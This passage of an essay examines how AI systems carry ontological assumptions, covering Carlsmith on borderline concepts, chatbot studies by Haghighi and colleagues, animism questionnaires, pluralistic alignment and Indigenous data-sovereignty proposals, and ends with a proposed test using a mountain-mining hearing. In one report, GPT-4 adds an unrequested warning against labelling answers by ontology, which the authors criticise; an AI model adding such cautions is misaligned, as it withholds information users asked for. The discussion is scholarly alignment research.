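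Carlsmith also reassures readers that unclear cases often matter less. Someone who values life may not be sure whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, but the features that make it a borderline case also give her less reason to care about it. That seems right when only one person's concept is involved. But a mountain's peace is a borderline case of peace only for the ministry. It may be the first example the herders think of, so an AI that discounted it as an edge case would be siding with the ministry.

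Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks that very capable systems will need to extend our idea of manipulation to cases we cannot follow, and that mistakes in doing so could be disastrous. The reassurance campaign is a small example of the difficulty. Truthfully telling the herders that the mine will not cause landslides is not manipulation, but paying a ritual specialist to announce that the mountain has agreed to the mine probably is. An official who thinks mountains cannot agree to anything may see the announcement as a kindness that deceives nobody about anything real. An AI that shares the official's view of what exists would need some other reason to object.

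Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's old worry that a machine told to check with us would run into borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". He thinks this is less serious for systems that do not push every concept to its limit. But "us" can go wrong here even without such pushing. A cautious, obedient AI might notice that "at peace" is ambiguous and ask which meaning to use, and the ministry would answer.

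## What present AI systems take to exist

A ministry official who asks a chatbot to summarise the objections to the mine will get a summary that already treats the mountain as a particular kind of thing, perhaps a heritage site or a source of water. The official may not notice that it could be treated differently. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can have an ontology in the same sense as a people if its answers regularly take certain beings and relations for granted, even if it doesn't believe in them or in anything else.

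### Four trees and fourteen questions

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) looked for such assumptions in pictures, answers and computer code. They first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can produce images, for a picture of a tree. They repeated the request, adding that the person asking was from Iran, then in Persian, and finally after stating that everything in the world is connected. Mentioning Iran changed the style, but the tree still had branches spreading evenly from a single trunk and no visible roots. Haghighi and colleagues conclude that a statement about what exists, like the one in the last request, can change what appears in the output in a way that a person's nationality does not.

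Roots are underground, so a picture without them may show only what someone standing in front of a tree would see. The researchers learned more by putting 14 questions, once each, to four chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. Asked what a human is, all four described a biological individual. GPT-4 and Bard added cultural or social aspects, but only as further facts about that individual. Bard mentioned the idea that humans are interconnected beings only after the researchers asked about non-Western views.

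The researchers also asked the chatbots what view of reality people might form if they had memorised all of a model's training texts. None of the chatbots' examples came from outside Western philosophy. When the researchers asked for non-Western examples, Bard's answer included Taoism and the Māori concept of *whakapapa*, roughly genealogy. GPT-4's answer put all Indigenous ontologies into one category, and GPT-3.5's did the same with African ones. The chatbots usually listed Western schools such as idealism and dualism separately and rarely labelled them Western.

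Haghighi and colleagues conclude that other ontologies are present in the training data but appear only when somebody asks for them. They could not inspect the data, but a model could hardly produce the word *whakapapa* unless its training texts contained it. If they are right, adding texts from more peoples would not be enough, because the default answer might stay the same and users who did not know to ask for other ontologies would never see them.

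One remedy is to label each answer with the ontology it assumes. When asked about this, GPT-4 generated a warning that such labels could confuse a general audience. Haghighi and colleagues object that the warning treats every other ontology as a distraction. Mentioning other ontologies would probably be a distraction in a recipe, but not in a report on a mine.

### Twenty-five characters without dreams

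Haghighi and colleagues also examined Generative Agents, a program from 2023 in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated town. The program records what happens to each character and chooses which memories to give the model based on how recent, relevant and important they are. The model scores their importance, and the developers expected it to score eating breakfast low and a break-up high. Only events in waking hours get a score, so if a character's dead father appeared in a dream and asked for something, the character would have no memory of it.

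Each character starts with a one-paragraph description that includes name, job and family. A user can set a character's stove on fire and she will react, but the program never revises her description, so she stays the same person even after an event that ought to change her life. In the developers' tests, people judged the characters more believable than human workers who had played the same parts. Haghighi and colleagues attribute this result to a standard of believability that left no room for the memory mistakes real people make.

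This part of the study has held up best over time. Its evidence is published code and documentation, which anyone can check, and putting a better language model in the same program would not add dreams to the input the model receives.

### What later tests add

The chatbot results are weaker. The researchers asked each question only once, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. They developed the questions in conversation with GPT-3.5 and interpreted the answers themselves. They say they wanted to show what kinds of assumptions such questions can bring out, not to measure how common those assumptions are. They also did not compare the chatbots' answers with people's, and most English speakers, asked what a human is, would probably not mention their ancestors either. The companies have since replaced all four systems with far more capable ones.

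No similar study of the leading models of 2026 seems to have appeared, at least among preprints, where such work usually comes out first. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) is the closest, but it tested three small models from 2024. Its questionnaire asks, for example, to what extent the average mountain has free will, the ocean has consciousness or a tree has a mind of its own. Each model answered every question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10, and 500 US residents had answered the same questions in 2023.

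| | Technology | Mountains, trees, the ocean and so on | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.84 | 5.73 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 3.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.41 | 2.92 |
| US residents | 1.86 | 2.36 | 6.25 |

On average, the models rated natural things about 2.3, almost the same as the US residents did, but no single model was close to that figure. The two Gemma models almost entirely denied that mountains and trees have minds. Llama rated cars and television sets nearly as high as natural things, so its score may reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale rather than animism. These differences do not support the hope that AI systems will converge on the same concepts, though giving small models a questionnaire is a weak test of it.

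The models also tended to deny life after death. On a scale from −1 for no to 1 for yes, they averaged −0.73, compared with 0.61 for Americans in a long-running survey. Kim and colleagues argue that safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious, also makes them attribute less mind to animals and nature and express less spiritual belief.

A low score on this questionnaire does not show that a model treats mountains as mere rock. The questions are about free will and consciousness, and someone can believe they owe a mountain a gift without having a theory of its psychology. A question about the average stone would also have been hard for the old Ojibwe man to answer, since he said only that some stones were alive.

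*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the internal parts that four small models use to choose between animate and inanimate continuations of an unfinished sentence. In each model, the researchers found a set of components that was necessary and sufficient for the task, but these worked unevenly on related tasks. A model needs this distinction to write normal English, but the distinction doesn't determine which things the model will treat as alive, just as Ojibwe grammar didn't determine whether its speakers treated stones as alive.

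### More values in the same categories

Researchers on pluralistic alignment, who want AI to serve people with different values, have proposed that models offer several reasonable answers, adapt to each user or match the spread of opinion in a population. Mushkani calls this outcome pluralism and thinks it does not address ontological flattening, because a system can do all of these things with categories that its developers fixed beforehand. For example, an AI could collect a score from every herder and miner and still measure the mountain's peace by the condition of its rock and ice.

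This is also why he distinguishes flattening from bias. A biased system puts things into the wrong categories. Flattening can happen even when a system sorts everything correctly, if the people affected had no say in the categories.

In one of his projects, 12 people rated streets for inclusiveness, and a model trained on such ratings then scored about 45,000 street images. Participants connected inclusiveness with safety, acceptance, belonging and what people do in a street, but the model had only images, so its scores could end up favouring streets that look nice. In another project, 12 people described 100 urban scenes, and he compared their answers with those of seven models. On some questions, the people disagreed more than they would have by chance. For those questions, it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for missing the majority answer, because that answer would not be a fact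 about the street even if more people were asked.

Mushkani would give the people affected a right to appeal, as well as the power to revise the categories and in some cases to stop a system's release. He admits that he has not shown that this improves outcomes, and his examples all come from his own earlier projects on cities. He would also rule out some ontologies, such as those that deny some people equal standing. Somebody would still have to decide which ontologies are acceptable, but he wants decisions to exclude one to be public and open to appeal.

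### Anthropology in 1920

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, thinks AI researchers are repeating the mistakes of early anthropologists, who often served colonial administrations by classifying peoples and translating their customs into terms officials could use. She compares AI alignment today to anthropology in 1920, when anthropologists were confident in their methods and extending their reach but knew little about how their classifications affected people.

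Schmer-Galunder's main distinction, between thin and thick description, comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A quick contraction of the eyelid may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick one explains what it meant. Clifford Geertz made thick description famous with his account of Balinese cockfights, where men bet a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly weaker. They did so to show loyalty and protect their reputations, but they looked irrational to anyone who thought they wanted to win money. Schmer-Galunder uses "thin alignment" to describe developers inferring values from behaviour without its context and then optimising for them. The alternative is "thick alignment", a term she borrows from the sociologist Alondra Nelson, which means finding out how values arise among people and what they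 mean to those people.

The comparison with anthropology in 1920 is too generous to AI research in one respect, because Bronisław Malinowski had by then spent years among the Trobriand Islanders, and few people who train models on other peoples' texts have comparable field experience. Schmer-Galunder admits that fieldwork lasting one to three years is impractical for developers, and offers a change of direction more than a method to replace it. Anthropologists have also disagreed over the past century about how to describe other peoples, so AI researchers who caught up with them would face the same disagreement.

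Thick description would help more with the cockfight than with the mountain. An observer could explain in detail what the offerings mean to the herders, and how they bind families and settle quarrels, while still assuming that nobody receives them. An AI that relied on this account would understand the herders much better but might still score only their feelings. Schmer-Galunder wants developers to go further and reconsider what a person is. But when she writes that "Indigenous American traditions" extend personhood to animals, plants and nature, she generalises much as the chatbots did.

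### What Indigenous authors and communities ask for

Some of the most recent demands are about who controls a description. *IKTRACE* (2026) presents a tool that finds and classifies representations of Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Inuit partners told its developers that Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's right to govern its own data, covers knowledge and language, and includes control over how communities are positioned when their knowledge is written down and shared. By this standard, a chatbot's description of Inuit ideas about animals could be accurate and still be unacceptable because no Inuit had agreed to it. The developers drew on experts with close ties to communities, and they intend community members to check the results.

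In the exhibition catalogue *Butterfly* (2025), Tyson Yunkaporta and Jack Manning Bancroft, of the Indigenous Knowledge Systems Lab at Deakin University in Australia, propose a "Kolab protocol" for working together on research and design in general, not specifically on AI. They offer it as an alternative to the "partnership" schemes that they blame for the failure of many Indigenous programmes. The protocol has four levels of relation, called "I", "us two", "us only" and "us all". Each level has its own way of looking at information, from single data points through connections and flows to whole fields. Their examples are a signal from ants, coming rain, the care of a waterway and the behaviour of a flood. A team that followed the protocol could not treat a herder's answer as a finished data point, because it would also have to work out what the answer was connected to.

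Earlier authors asked what an AI system itself is. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how AI might fit into a network of kin that already includes animals, rocks and mountains. A 2020 position paper from the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, edited by Lewis, extends ethical responsibility to the materials in the hardware, from their extraction from the earth to their return to it. On that view, a company that wanted to treat the herders' mountain properly would also have to consider the other mountains that were mined for the materials in its chips.

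These proposals differ too much to form a single Indigenous position. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, warn that even supporters of a pluriverse may treat "Indigenous communities" as a unit with fixed preferences. The Ngöbe, for example, split almost evenly over what plants can do, so a single profile would be wrong about roughly half of them.

### Describing an ontology and acting by it

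Someone who uses current models may find much of this criticism dated. A good model can clearly describe how an Achuar hunter, an Andean herder and a geologist would each regard a mountain, and its training data probably contain more ethnography than any anthropologist has read. Models can still make mistakes. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, which had to identify features such as a ritual's function or duration in 567 texts from 73 cultures. But developers have since released stronger models, and models keep improving at tasks like describing ontologies.

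Describing an ontology is different from acting on it. A priest who has lost his faith can explain the Mass, and the boy in Sri Lanka who knelt before a monk could act out a hierarchy he could not have described. Haghighi and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the chatbots, some of which could define a human in several ways when asked but treated humans as biological individuals in their other answers.

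A better test would give a model an ordinary task and never mention ontology. In Labrador, the panel that reviewed the dam took an elder's warning about the beings in a hill and filed it under heritage and culture. A researcher could give a model the record of a similar hearing about the herders' mountain, ask for a list of risks and a plan for compensation, and see where the model put the herders' warnings, if anywhere.

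The researcher would need two versions of the record that differ only in what the herders say about the mountain. In one, they say that they owe it offerings and that it will be angry if they leave. In the other, they say just as strongly that they love the view. A model that acts on the difference should produce different plans. The first plan might include finding out whether the offerings could continue and who is entitled to speak to the mountain, while the second might include finding another place with a good view. The landslide forecast should be the same in both versions. A model that raised the risk because the herders expected the mountain's anger would be adjusting its forecast to agree with them.

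Some of the herders in each version should disagree with the rest, to show whether the model takes account of individual views or assigns all the herders the ontology of their people. The researcher should repeat the test many times, in the herders' language as well as in English, and have herders judge the plans without knowing which model wrote them. The test should also include long tasks, in which the model drafts a budget many steps after reading the record, since a concern can appear in the summary but be missing from the budget.

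To pass, the model would have to let what the herders say exists affect what it counts as a loss, though it would not have to adopt their ontology. It fails if it explains earth-beings well when asked but still offers both groups a viewing platform on the next ridge.
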